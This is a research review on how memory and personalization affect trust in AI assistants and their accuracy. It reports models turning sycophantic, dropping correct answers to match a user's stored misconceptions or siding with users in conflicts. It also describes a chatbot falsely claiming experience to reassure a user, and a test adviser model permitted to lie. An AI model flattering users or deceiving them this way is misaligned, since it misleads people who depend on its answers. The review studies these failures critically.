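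Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups. By the paper's estimates, the profile group closed at least half of its gap by the fifth day and the memory group about a quarter. At the end of the trial, people in both personalized groups also agreed less than the others that seeking advice from AI is acceptable. These comparisons were exploratory, so the researchers didn't correct them for the number of tests. Still, they don't support the idea that personalization makes people more receptive to advice.

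### Impossible uses for a paperclip

The trial also measured what people did with bad suggestions. After the last conversation, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from the assistant and copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router. The researchers classed the other ten, which included slicing loaves of bread and extending a wifi signal, as impossible.

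Participants believed that they would earn 10 cents for each valid use and another $2 if every use on their list was valid. (Everyone actually received the maximum of $4.) Copying all 20 suggestions would therefore earn $1, and copying only the ten plausible ones would earn $3. Someone whose list was valid so far would gain by adding a doubtful use only if:

0.10 × *p* > 2 × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that the doubtful use is valid, and the condition holds only when *p* is above about 95%, so anyone trying to maximize their pay had a good reason to reject suggestions they weren't sure about.

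On average, people who had used the memory chatbot accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than people who had used the ordinary one, and those who had used the profile chatbot accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported standard errors, run from about −0.3 to 0.5 and from −0.2 to 0.6. Personalization is therefore unlikely to have added much more than half an impossible suggestion out of ten. The paper doesn't report how many impossible suggestions people accepted on average, so the result is of little use for judging how much they overrelied on the assistant in general.

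The memory group also accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions (p = 0.027). If that difference is real, it is a benefit, because the group took more good suggestions without clearly taking more bad ones. But this comparison was also exploratory, and the researchers didn't test whether memory affected plausible suggestions more than impossible ones.

The task was a weak test of whether people overtrust a personalized assistant. Everyone saw the same prepared list, which made no use of their profile or memories, and paperclips have little to do with relationships. A user could put too much trust in the chatbot's advice about her sister and still doubt that a paperclip extends a wifi signal. The task mostly tests whether trust in one kind of advice spreads to another.

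The scoring may also have hidden a difference. Some of the "impossible" uses are possible, such as using a magnetized steel paperclip as a compass needle, so a person who accepted that suggestion may have known it would work. The AI model that scored the lists also counted any use that matched a suggestion in meaning, even if the person had thought of it without opening the window. Both problems add noise, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

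### Separating memory from repeated use

The trial could distinguish the effect of personalization from the effect of repeated use because one group kept returning to a chatbot that remembered nothing. A simple model of a daily rating shows why this matters:

rating on day *t* = *a* + *b* × (*t* − 1) + *M* × [*c* + *d* × (*t* − 1)]

*M* is 1 for someone whose chatbot has a memory and 0 for anyone else. Without a memory, the chatbot's rating starts at *a* and rises by *b* each day. The memory changes the starting rating by *c* and the daily rise by *d*.

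For closeness, *b* was 0.15 and *d* was 0.03, a result that could easily be due to chance. Over the four days after the first, closeness rose by 0.60 points with the ordinary chatbot and 0.72 with the memory chatbot. A researcher who followed only the memory group might credit the memory for the rise, although closeness rose five sixths as much with the ordinary chatbot.

An experiment with a single session can estimate only *a* and *c*. It can't detect a rise over time or show whether memory makes that rise steeper. Ordinary use doesn't separate the two effects either, because the longer the traveller keeps her assistant, the more it has stored about her and the more used to it she is.

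We can't tell whether repeated use itself caused the rise, because the researchers didn't vary how many sessions people had. People also seem to have discussed the five topics in the same order, and a chatbot may be more useful for planning a real conversation, as they did on the last day, than for describing an ideal relationship, as they did on the first. People may also have learned to ask for what they wanted, in which case the chatbot did become more useful to them. About 10% of those who started the trial dropped out, and their ratings might not have risen.

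### A month of conversations

The longest trial also found no effects from memory. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama, Meta's AI model, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly gave about half of them a chatbot with a memory made up of daily and weekly summaries of earlier conversations.

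Users clearly noticed the memory. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, people whose AI had the memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those without it. But they found the AI no more likeable, engaging or helpful than the others did, and the memory made no difference to their emotional or social health.

Memory moved the average rating of the AI 3.0 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale from "tool" to "friend" (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.5). It also made AI assistants seem 4.5 points more conscious. These effects are small, but they suggest that remembering users can make an assistant feel more like a companion without making it seem more helpful.

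The trial was designed mainly to study "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to produce more or less of it. This moved people's answers 14.5 points towards "friend", nearly five times as far as the memory did.

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the colder ones more. A single-session experiment would have found the larger difference but could not have shown that it would shrink.

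Repeated use doesn't always raise people's opinion of a chatbot. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of a companion chatbot for 14 days, and their helpfulness ratings rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics found the AI less helpful as the month went on, relative to people who discussed politics. The steady rise in the DeepMind trial therefore might not have lasted beyond its five days.

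### What users say about personalization

People who use chatbots for emotional support often connect personalization with trust. In *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), 24 frequent users kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. Seventeen said they came to trust the AI partly by learning to shape its responses. They gave it feedback, rewrote their prompts or asked it to remember how they wanted it to reply. One said that "the specificity of my instructions makes me trust the AI a bit more".

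One participant felt unseen by the AI, changed the prompt and then felt "more seen". The participant preferred the new answers, which may also have been more useful, but feeling understood is poor evidence that the advice is right. In another participant's chat, the AI reassured someone who feared being found by an abusive relative. It claimed to have seen many people in that situation and said that none had been found by their abusers. The reassurance may have fit the user's worries, but a chatbot has no such experience.

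*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) found the same connection in a larger survey of 1,343 people in seven countries who had used AI for emotional support. In a statistical model that held several other qualities of the AI constant, people who rated personalization one standard deviation higher reported 0.26 standard deviations more trust. The figure for privacy was 0.49.

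The link with personalization was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands and wasn't significant in Britain and the United States. Kirk and colleagues ran their trial in Britain, so the survey and trial results differ less than the overall figure of 0.26 suggests.

### Why surveys and trials can disagree

The survey measured how personalized an AI seemed, while the trials controlled whether it had personal information. Even when the AI had no memory in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalized than the colder ones. People may therefore call an AI personalized because they find it warm, and trust it for the same reason.

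This could produce a strong correlation even if personalization had no effect on trust. Suppose that people's ratings of personalization and trust both depend on how much they like their AI, with a correlation of 0.87 in each case, and have nothing else in common. Then:

correlation between personalization and trust = 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76

Amat-Lefort and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.75. Their model allows for several other ratings, such as how humanlike the AI seems, but has no separate measure of liking. They asked about everything in one questionnaire, so they can't tell whether personalization came before trust.

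Both the interviews and the survey included only people who used AI for emotional support. A sample of frequent users is unlikely to include someone who gave up after a week of rewriting prompts without success. The users who kept going can't easily tell why their trust grew, because they don't know how they would have felt after the same months with an assistant that remembered nothing.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because neither trial used a standard trust questionnaire. If the survey's figure of 0.26 does describe cause and effect, the DeepMind profile, which made the chatbot seem 0.79 standard deviations more personalized, should have raised trust by 0.79 × 0.26, or about 0.2 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups of 330 would miss an effect that small about one time in four, so the DeepMind trial alone can't rule it out. Kirk and colleagues' trial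 had groups about three times as large and a very noticeable memory, yet it showed no effect on helpfulness. That is harder to explain if personalization generally improves people's opinion of an AI.

The people in the interviews also customized and taught their assistants, which neither trial tested. This seems more likely to create a feeling of ownership than the automatic tailoring in the trials. Researchers could test whether it matters by randomly assigning people to spend several weeks either correcting and instructing an assistant or using one without changing it.

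### Familiarity and trust

Some of what users call trust may be familiarity. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Volpato and colleagues say that trust involves some thought about whether the benefits of depending on something outweigh the risks, while familiarity can develop without any. One participant who had used AI for support for six months said that starting a conversation now happened "kind of" automatically. The researchers warn that customizing an AI could create a familiarity that feels like trust but is a poor reason to depend on it.

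Familiarity doesn't necessarily stop people from thinking critically. Of the 24 participants, 21 were aware of their control over the conversation, and most of them said they judged the AI's answers for themselves. Some compared its answers with what a doctor had told them or asked for its sources. However, they were describing their own habits, and the study didn't test whether they caught errors.

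People's stated trust in an AI can also differ from how much they rely on it. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because it was socially easier to ask. A user who feels at ease with her assistant might likewise keep consulting it even if she doesn't think it is very accurate.

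*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, argues that appropriate reliance depends on whether people adjust their trust when they get evidence of how well the system performs, and whether they take more care when more is at stake. In the DeepMind trial, people's confidence in a chatbot rose over five days, but they were given no evidence of how well it performed, so the trial can't show whether they would have revised their opinion after finding a mistake.

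## How personalization changes an assistant's accuracy

Users can end up trusting an assistant too much even if their trust never rises, because its accuracy can fall. In the two long trials, giving a chatbot a memory did little to raise people's opinion of it, but neither trial tested whether the memory made its answers worse. Other researchers have tested this by asking models the same questions with and without information about a user.

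### How a stored belief reaches an answer

An assistant's memory is usually a store of text outside the language model. After a conversation, the memory system saves what seems worth keeping as short notes. When the user asks something new, the system retrieves notes and adds them to the prompt with the question. The model bases its answer on the whole prompt, so a note can affect the answer even if it is irrelevant to which answer is correct.

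*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical question about which lifestyle factors do not distort comparisons between the health of vegetarians and meat-eaters. With no information about the user, the model correctly chose option D. In an earlier conversation, a simulated user had insisted that smoking habits are much the same whatever people eat. The assistant had replied that they often differ and that studies should allow for this.

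A memory system called Mem0 turned that conversation into a note that the user believed smoking habits were similar across dietary groups. The note left out the assistant's reply. With the note in the prompt, the model switched to option A, the wrong answer that the user's belief supported. When the researchers instead used a summary of both sides of the conversation, the model stayed with D.

This tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, which suggests that the model is seeking approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a different explanation. Models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in a prompt, including claims from outside sources, and they defer to users even when no approval is at stake. In this account, the mistake is to give a user's claim more weight than the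 evidence for it deserves:

odds afterwards = odds before × weight of the user's belief

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the right answer and 20% to the user's answer (these numbers are invented). The odds of the user's answer against the right one are 20 to 70, or 0.29. If the user is right 60% of the time when choosing between two such answers, the model should multiply those odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 to account for her belief. That raises the odds to 0.43, so the model should keep its answer. If it multiplies by 4 instead, the odds rise to 1.14 and it switches to the user's answer. Had the model started at 97% and 2%, multiplying by 4 would have raised the odds only to 0.08. This may be why Bensal and colleagues found almost no sycophancy on a set of mathematics questions that GPT-5.2 got right about 97% of the time.

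### Planting misconceptions in a memory

The vegetarian question comes from MIST, a test that Bensal and colleagues built from 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each science question, a language model chose a plausible wrong answer and generated a misconception that would lead to it. For each dilemma, it generated a belief that could lead someone to choose the worse action. Two models then simulated a conversation in which a user kept asserting the misconception or belief and an assistant politely corrected it.

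Five models later answered the questions with no context, with a transcript of the conversation, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The researchers measured how often a model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one:

sycophancy = P(user's wrong answer with context | right answer without it)

The table compares the transcript with Mem0, which had the largest effect on the moral dilemmas:

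| | Science, transcript | Science, Mem0 | Moral, transcript | Moral, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.5% | 14.4% | 6.4% | 55.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 16.2% | 69.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 46.7% |

The effects on moral answers are large but hard to interpret. In one dilemma, a bully demands lunch money from everyone in a room. Standing up to him is labeled the right answer, and running away is labeled the wrong one. The dilemmas come from a collection that left out controversial norms, but an assistant that remembers that its user prefers to avoid fights could reasonably suggest leaving.

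The science questions are a better guide to factual accuracy, and the effect there is much smaller. In a separate set of five runs, GPT-5.2 got 87.9% of them right with no context and 85.7% with Mem0. Even this fall of 2.2 percentage points overstates the effect on ordinary use, because MIST supplies a misconception about every question:

overall fall in accuracy = share of questions affected × fall on those questions

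If one in twenty of a user's questions touched on a misconception in her memory, a 2.2-point drop in accuracy on those questions would lower her assistant's overall accuracy by about 0.1 points. But the errors would be on subjects she was already wrong about, and she may be less likely to check an answer that agrees with her.

Remembering a user's beliefs can also correct a model's errors. When the simulated user was right and the assistant agreed, Mem0's notes led GPT-5.2 to correct 38% of the science questions it had got wrong on its own. When the user was wrong and the assistant agreed, the notes led it to miss 4.1% of the questions it had got right. With 88 of 100 questions right at the start, notes from a user who was always right would add about 4.5 correct answers, and notes from one who was always wrong would remove about 3.6. On these figures, the memory would improve accuracy for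 anyone who was right more than about 44% of the time. But this assumes that users are equally likely to be right on every question, and they probably do worse on the ones a strong model gets wrong.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) supports the main finding. All three models tested became less accurate on objective questions when a natural-sounding memory that pointed to a wrong answer came before the question.

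### What the notes leave out

Models made fewer sycophantic errors when given the transcript than when given Mem0's notes, even though the transcript contained everything the user had said. Bensal and colleagues therefore attribute the extra errors to how Mem0 extracts notes, which tends to keep the user's misconception and drop the correction.

Sycophancy may depend partly on what a memory system stores from conversations. When the assistant firmly challenged the user instead of agreeing, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which stores some of what the assistant says. It barely changed with Mem0, which mainly stores what the user says (43.7% against 42.1%). When the user eventually accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. A user who changes her mind but never tells the assistant may therefore keep getting answers based on her old belief.

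The wording of the prompt also contributed to sycophancy. With the same minimal prompt, the sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas was 27.7% for the notes and 12.6% for the transcript. Presenting the transcript as a list of "available memories" raised its rate to 21.4%. Summaries of many different lengths all produced less sycophancy than the notes did, so shortening the conversation was not the main problem.

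The researchers then tried three changes to Mem0. The first warned the model that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions. The second made Mem0 take notes on the assistant's messages as well, and the third replaced the notes with a summary of both sides. To make sure that these changes didn't damage the memory, they also tested recall of long conversations:

| | Mem0 | Warning | Assistant's messages included | Summary |
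|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, science | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Sycophancy, moral | 41.0% | 26.5% | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy on recall test | 73.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, though the moral rate was still about twice as high as with the transcript. The summaries also had no way to reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate. To include the assistant's messages, the researchers labelled every message as the user's, so some notes recorded the misconception and its correction as conflicting views held by the same person. Keeping the correction did not always help either. Zep's notes on the vegetarian conversation included the assistant's advice to account for smoking, but the model still switched to the wrong answer.

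### Advice that takes the user's side

MIST used simulated users, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks.

The study measured two kinds of sycophancy. One, agreement sycophancy, is excessive agreement or flattery. The researchers tested for it with ten requests for personal advice adapted from posts on a Reddit forum. Each request described a conflict and asked "Was I wrong?", and the forum had judged the original writer to be in the wrong every time. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers and agreed with the majority of human raters about 82% of the time.

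Five models gave advice with no context, with unrelated conversations, with a student's real conversations, or with a memory profile drawn from those conversations. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without context and how many percentage points each type of context added. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
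|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9* | +12* | +45* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 | +2 | +33* |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5* | +4* | +16* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15* | +25* | −6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9* | +5 | +3 |

The largest rise, which the paper reports as "+45%", was 45 percentage points, from 30% to about 75% for Gemini. This estimate is for students who were neither men nor liberal, but differences between groups were not significant, and the average rise across all 38 students was about 42 points.

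Something other than knowledge of the user may have caused these increases. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, the two models tested on this, were not significantly more sycophantic towards students whose personalities they had inferred more accurately. Even unrelated conversations raised the rate for three of the five models, though they lowered it for GPT-5.1. The prompt containing the memory profile also instructed the model to base its response on the user's personality traits. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the user's information. The wording of the prompts may also have mattered more in the DeepMind trial.

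These results measure leniency more than factual accuracy. One of the ten users had asked a friend to wear a hairnet after repeatedly finding hair in her cooking, and many people would call that reasonable. The researchers had also shortened the posts, which could have removed details that made the writers look worse. This could inflate the rates in every column, but it doesn't explain why Gemini sided with the user so much more often when it had a profile.

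The second kind, perspective sycophancy, occurs when a model reflects a user's viewpoint too much. Students rated on a four-point scale how closely models' explanations of government policies matched their own politics. Including the students' conversations did not, on its own, make a significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 higher for GPT-4.1 Mini than when it could infer nothing. An explanation can lean towards a user's politics without containing a false statement, so a test of factual accuracy might miss this change.

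A friendlier manner may also make an assistant less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training also makes models more sycophantic, even though the instructions for rewriting answers in a warmer style said to preserve every factual detail. But training changes the model itself, while choosing a friendly style usually only adds an instruction to the prompt. The finding is a reason to test whether such settings reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that they do.

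### Factual questions that resemble the user's history

A user's history can mislead a model even when it contains no misconception. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe "personalization-induced hallucinations", in which a model answers a factual question correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. They built PFQABench to study these errors, using 500 questions about users' past conversations and 500 factual questions. The factual questions cover subjects similar to the user's conversations, but their answers don't depend on those conversations.

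They also developed a correction method called Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers. The effect of a user's history at one layer is the difference between two such lists:

shift = numbers with history − numbers without history

A detector uses the numbers in a late layer to estimate the risk that the history is distorting a factual answer. In the version with the best overall results, the system subtracts the shift when the risk is high, which removes the history's effect at that layer. When the risk is lower, it makes a smaller adjustment towards the patterns typical of either factual or personal answers.

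The table shows accuracy when the models received relevant passages from the user's past conversations:

| | Factual questions | With correction | Personal questions | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 80.4% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.4% | 79.2% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 30.0% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 36.0% |

The correction restored factual accuracy with little harm to the personal answers. But the low scores in the first column are a poor estimate of the harm that memory does in ordinary use. The researchers chose confusing questions and told the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which didn't contain the facts they needed. A model that followed this instruction could fail a question it would have answered correctly if told to use the history only where it helped.

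Sun and colleagues trained the detector to distinguish factual questions whose answers the history had made worse from personal questions that the history had helped answer, so it could do well just by recognizing which questions were about the user, without detecting any distortion. Such a detector would still be useful, but it might fail on questions that need both personal and general facts.

The researchers also tested whether errors would spread to someone learning from a personalized model, using small language models in place of human learners. Each learner questioned a larger model about facts the learner didn't know and then took a test. Learners with a personalized teacher were 10.5% less accurate on average, and the correction improved their results by 7.0%.

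The two teachers' prompts also differed in ways unrelated to what they knew about the learner. The ordinary teacher was told to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation suitable for a beginner, while the personalized teacher was told to give a concise answer based on the chat history. The ordinary teacher might therefore have done better even if neither had known anything about the learner, so the experiment can't show how much personalization itself harmed learning. It also can't show whether a person would have accepted the same errors.

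### Better marketing campaigns

Personalizing an assistant can also improve the work people do with it. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign for an imaginary company selling lab-grown meat. Everyone first completed psychological and creativity tests and an interview with a chatbot about their experience and way of working. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an assistant with no profile, their own profile or another participant's profile.

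A language model rated the campaigns from 1 to 10. Campaigns by people whose assistant had their own profile scored 0.59 points higher than those by people with the ordinary assistant (p = 0.005). The ratings correlated fairly well (0.72) with those of human experts on a sample of 100 campaigns. Other language models also rated the personalized group higher, but only by about 0.35 points.

It is less clear whether the profile had to be the user's own. In an analysis that adjusted for marketing skills, the estimated benefit was 2.4 points for people's own profiles and 1.4 for someone else's, each with a standard error of 1.1. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, but they are too uncertain to show that one kind of profile was better. About 90% of people in both groups said the assistant seemed tailored to them, much as Forer's students saw themselves in identical sketches.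 Any detailed profile might have prompted the assistant to give more specific suggestions.

Trust also rose, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale, but the increase did not statistically account for the better campaigns. People with their own profiles evaluated the assistant's responses slightly less critically, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The rise in trust may have been deserved, since the assistant helped people produce better work. A marketing campaign has no right answer, so the study can't show whether trust rose more than it should have.

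The benefit also depends on what it is compared with. When the researchers had the AI write 100 campaigns alone, all scored 8 out of 10, as high as the best third of the campaigns people wrote with its help. But the AI's campaigns were much more alike than the ones people wrote with its help, and a company might prefer a distinctive campaign to another competent one.

### When should an answer depend on the user?

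A marketing assistant can help more if it knows that its user has never run a campaign, but the evidence on how smoking affects health is the same whoever asks. *PersistBench* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and defines sycophancy as a memory inappropriately influencing an answer that should be factual and independent of the user's beliefs or attributes.

But many factual questions do depend on the person asking. The passport rules for a trip can depend on the traveller's nationality, so an assistant that remembers it can give a more accurate answer:

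| What the assistant remembers | What the traveller asks | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| She has a Canadian passport | How long must my passport be valid? | Possibly the answer |
| She thinks three months is enough | How long must my passport be valid? | Nothing, if the assistant can look up the rule |
| She likes short answers | How long must my passport be valid? | Only the wording |
| She is allergic to peanuts | What should I cook tonight? | The recipe |

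An assistant's answers about the user can also be right or wrong. If she asks about a trip she never mentioned, the assistant should say it has no record of the trip. *OP-Bench* (2026) counts confirming such a false memory as another form of sycophancy.

A memory system could label each note as a fact about the user or as something she believes, but some notes are both. "I can't eat gluten" might be a diagnosis or a guess. A cautious assistant would leave gluten out of a recipe either way, but would not treat the statement as evidence that she has coeliac disease. Making a model ignore what users tell it would not solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues found that the parts of a model that support deference to users also help it learn from other information in the prompt. Stopping it from repeating the traveller's three-month rule could therefore also make it worse at using her nationality.

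## Whether users notice that an assistant is wrong

An assistant that repeats its user's mistaken three-month passport rule does less harm if she soon discovers the mistake, because she can then correct her travel plans and her opinion of the assistant. Some of the earliest research on whether people notice a computer's errors and rely on it less afterwards comes from aviation, where systems that warn pilots of problems occasionally miss one or raise a false alarm.

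### A flight with an imperfect aid

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it misses, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it with a simulated flight in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

In the experiment, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight flights, they also had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times. These students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

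An error of omission is missing an event because the aid didn't announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). An error of commission is following a wrong instruction from the aid. Students with the aid did this an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%).

In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without it (88.7 compared with 83.7). They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled well and lost about 6 on the other 12. The researchers' summary, that people without the aid out-performed people with it, is true of the events the aid missed but not of the overall result. Students with the aid could have done better still by glancing at the gauges at each announcement.

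On average, the students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, a trust gap of −13 points. Yet they followed it when it contradicted instruments that they knew were always right, so people can overrely on a system without overestimating it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), although they reported this feeling only after the flights.

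In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies. Neither adding a co-pilot nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but didn't reduce errors of omission.

### Why people stop looking

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and explains much of it by attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. It appears when other tasks compete for attention, as the joystick did in the flight experiment. Experts are also prone to it, and practice alone doesn't remove it. Even people who look at a gauge can fail to take in what it shows.

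Parasuraman and Manzey also describe how complacency can grow. Each time someone skips a check and nothing seems to go wrong, skipping the next one feels safer. Noticing a failure can break this cycle, but if she misses it, she thinks the system worked again. Chatbot users are especially likely to miss failures because they have no instrument reading to compare the answer with.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

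*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience how far to rely on an AI. The four preregistered experiments used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and the intuitive one was often wrong. One asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). Students in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

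Each student answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The researchers warned students that it might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second was the same but without this feedback.

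In both, the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, and the adviser's answer to it was right about half the time. The third experiment randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and used the question that each student had been most confidently right about. The adviser was therefore always wrong on the fifth question, and every student who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The table shows how many switched:

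| Adviser's record | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Some unsure students would have switched without any advice. Jones and colleagues estimate this share from *c*, the student's original confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

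chance of switching anyway = (1 − *c*) / 2

In the first experiment, students' confidence on the fifth question averaged 0.21, so about 40% might have switched anyway. A larger share, 61%, followed the adviser that had been wrong on all four previous questions. In the third experiment, confidence averaged 0.95 and the expected share was only about 3%. Despite feedback, 21% followed the always-wrong adviser, but this was not reliably more than the expected share.

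Without feedback, students followed the always-wrong adviser at least as often as the always-right one. The 10-point difference in favor of the always-wrong adviser in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. With about 50 students in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points in favor of the always-right adviser to 30 points in favor of the always-wrong one. Students may therefore have trusted the accurate adviser modestly more, but neither experiment found any sign of this in their final answers.

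Feedback also made students more likely to accept wrong advice. In the third experiment, 67% of students who knew that their adviser had been right four times gave up a right answer for its wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback. The first group had good reason to trust the adviser, but they couldn't tell from its track record that this particular answer was wrong.

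### Why four wrong answers made so little difference

The design made the bad adviser hard to recognize. Every adviser agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two:

| | Student was right (two questions) | Student was wrong (two questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right adviser | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Always-wrong adviser | Disagrees | Agrees |

The students had been very confident on all four questions. Without feedback, both advisers seemed to agree with them half the time, so only the quality of the advisers' arguments could show which one was bad. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed a cue people normally use.

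In these experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People are probably right more often about everyday matters than about trick questions, so outside the laboratory, an assistant that contradicts something its user is sure of is often wrong. Users might therefore recognize a bad assistant sooner than the students did. But a sycophantic assistant that uses its memory to repeat a user's beliefs would seldom contradict her, so she could lose this cue.

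The adviser's arguments gave students some indication of whether its answers were true. In the first conversation of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, students switched to its answer 88% of the time if it was true and 54% if it was false. Yet resisting false answers didn't make them warier later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

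Students' beliefs about the adviser also didn't match their behavior. Without feedback, they thought the always-wrong adviser had been incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. With feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most of those who were unsure of their answer still followed it.

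In earlier experiments where people lost trust in a system, they could see its errors. The forecasters who rejected a better model had learned the true results, and the people who corrected a face detector could see which faces it had missed. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant can make as many errors as those systems and keep its influence if its users never find out about them.

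The students had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for accuracy. People might be more careful when mistakes have consequences for them.

### Feedback with money at stake

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave let 1,372 people consult an AI about reasoning puzzles and used hidden instructions to make its answers right or wrong. In their first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right than when they had no AI, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

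In the third experiment, researchers offered half of the 450 participants a 20-cent bonus for right answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Even these participants rejected only 42% of the AI's wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the feedback, because the same people were also offered money.

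### AI advisers and human ones

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, using 386 American adults recruited online. Some got advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant, who also had to defend an assigned answer. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with the AI recognized it. Everyone got feedback.

Across all the conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's answer 65% of the time. Even in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them, while 50% switched to the human's.

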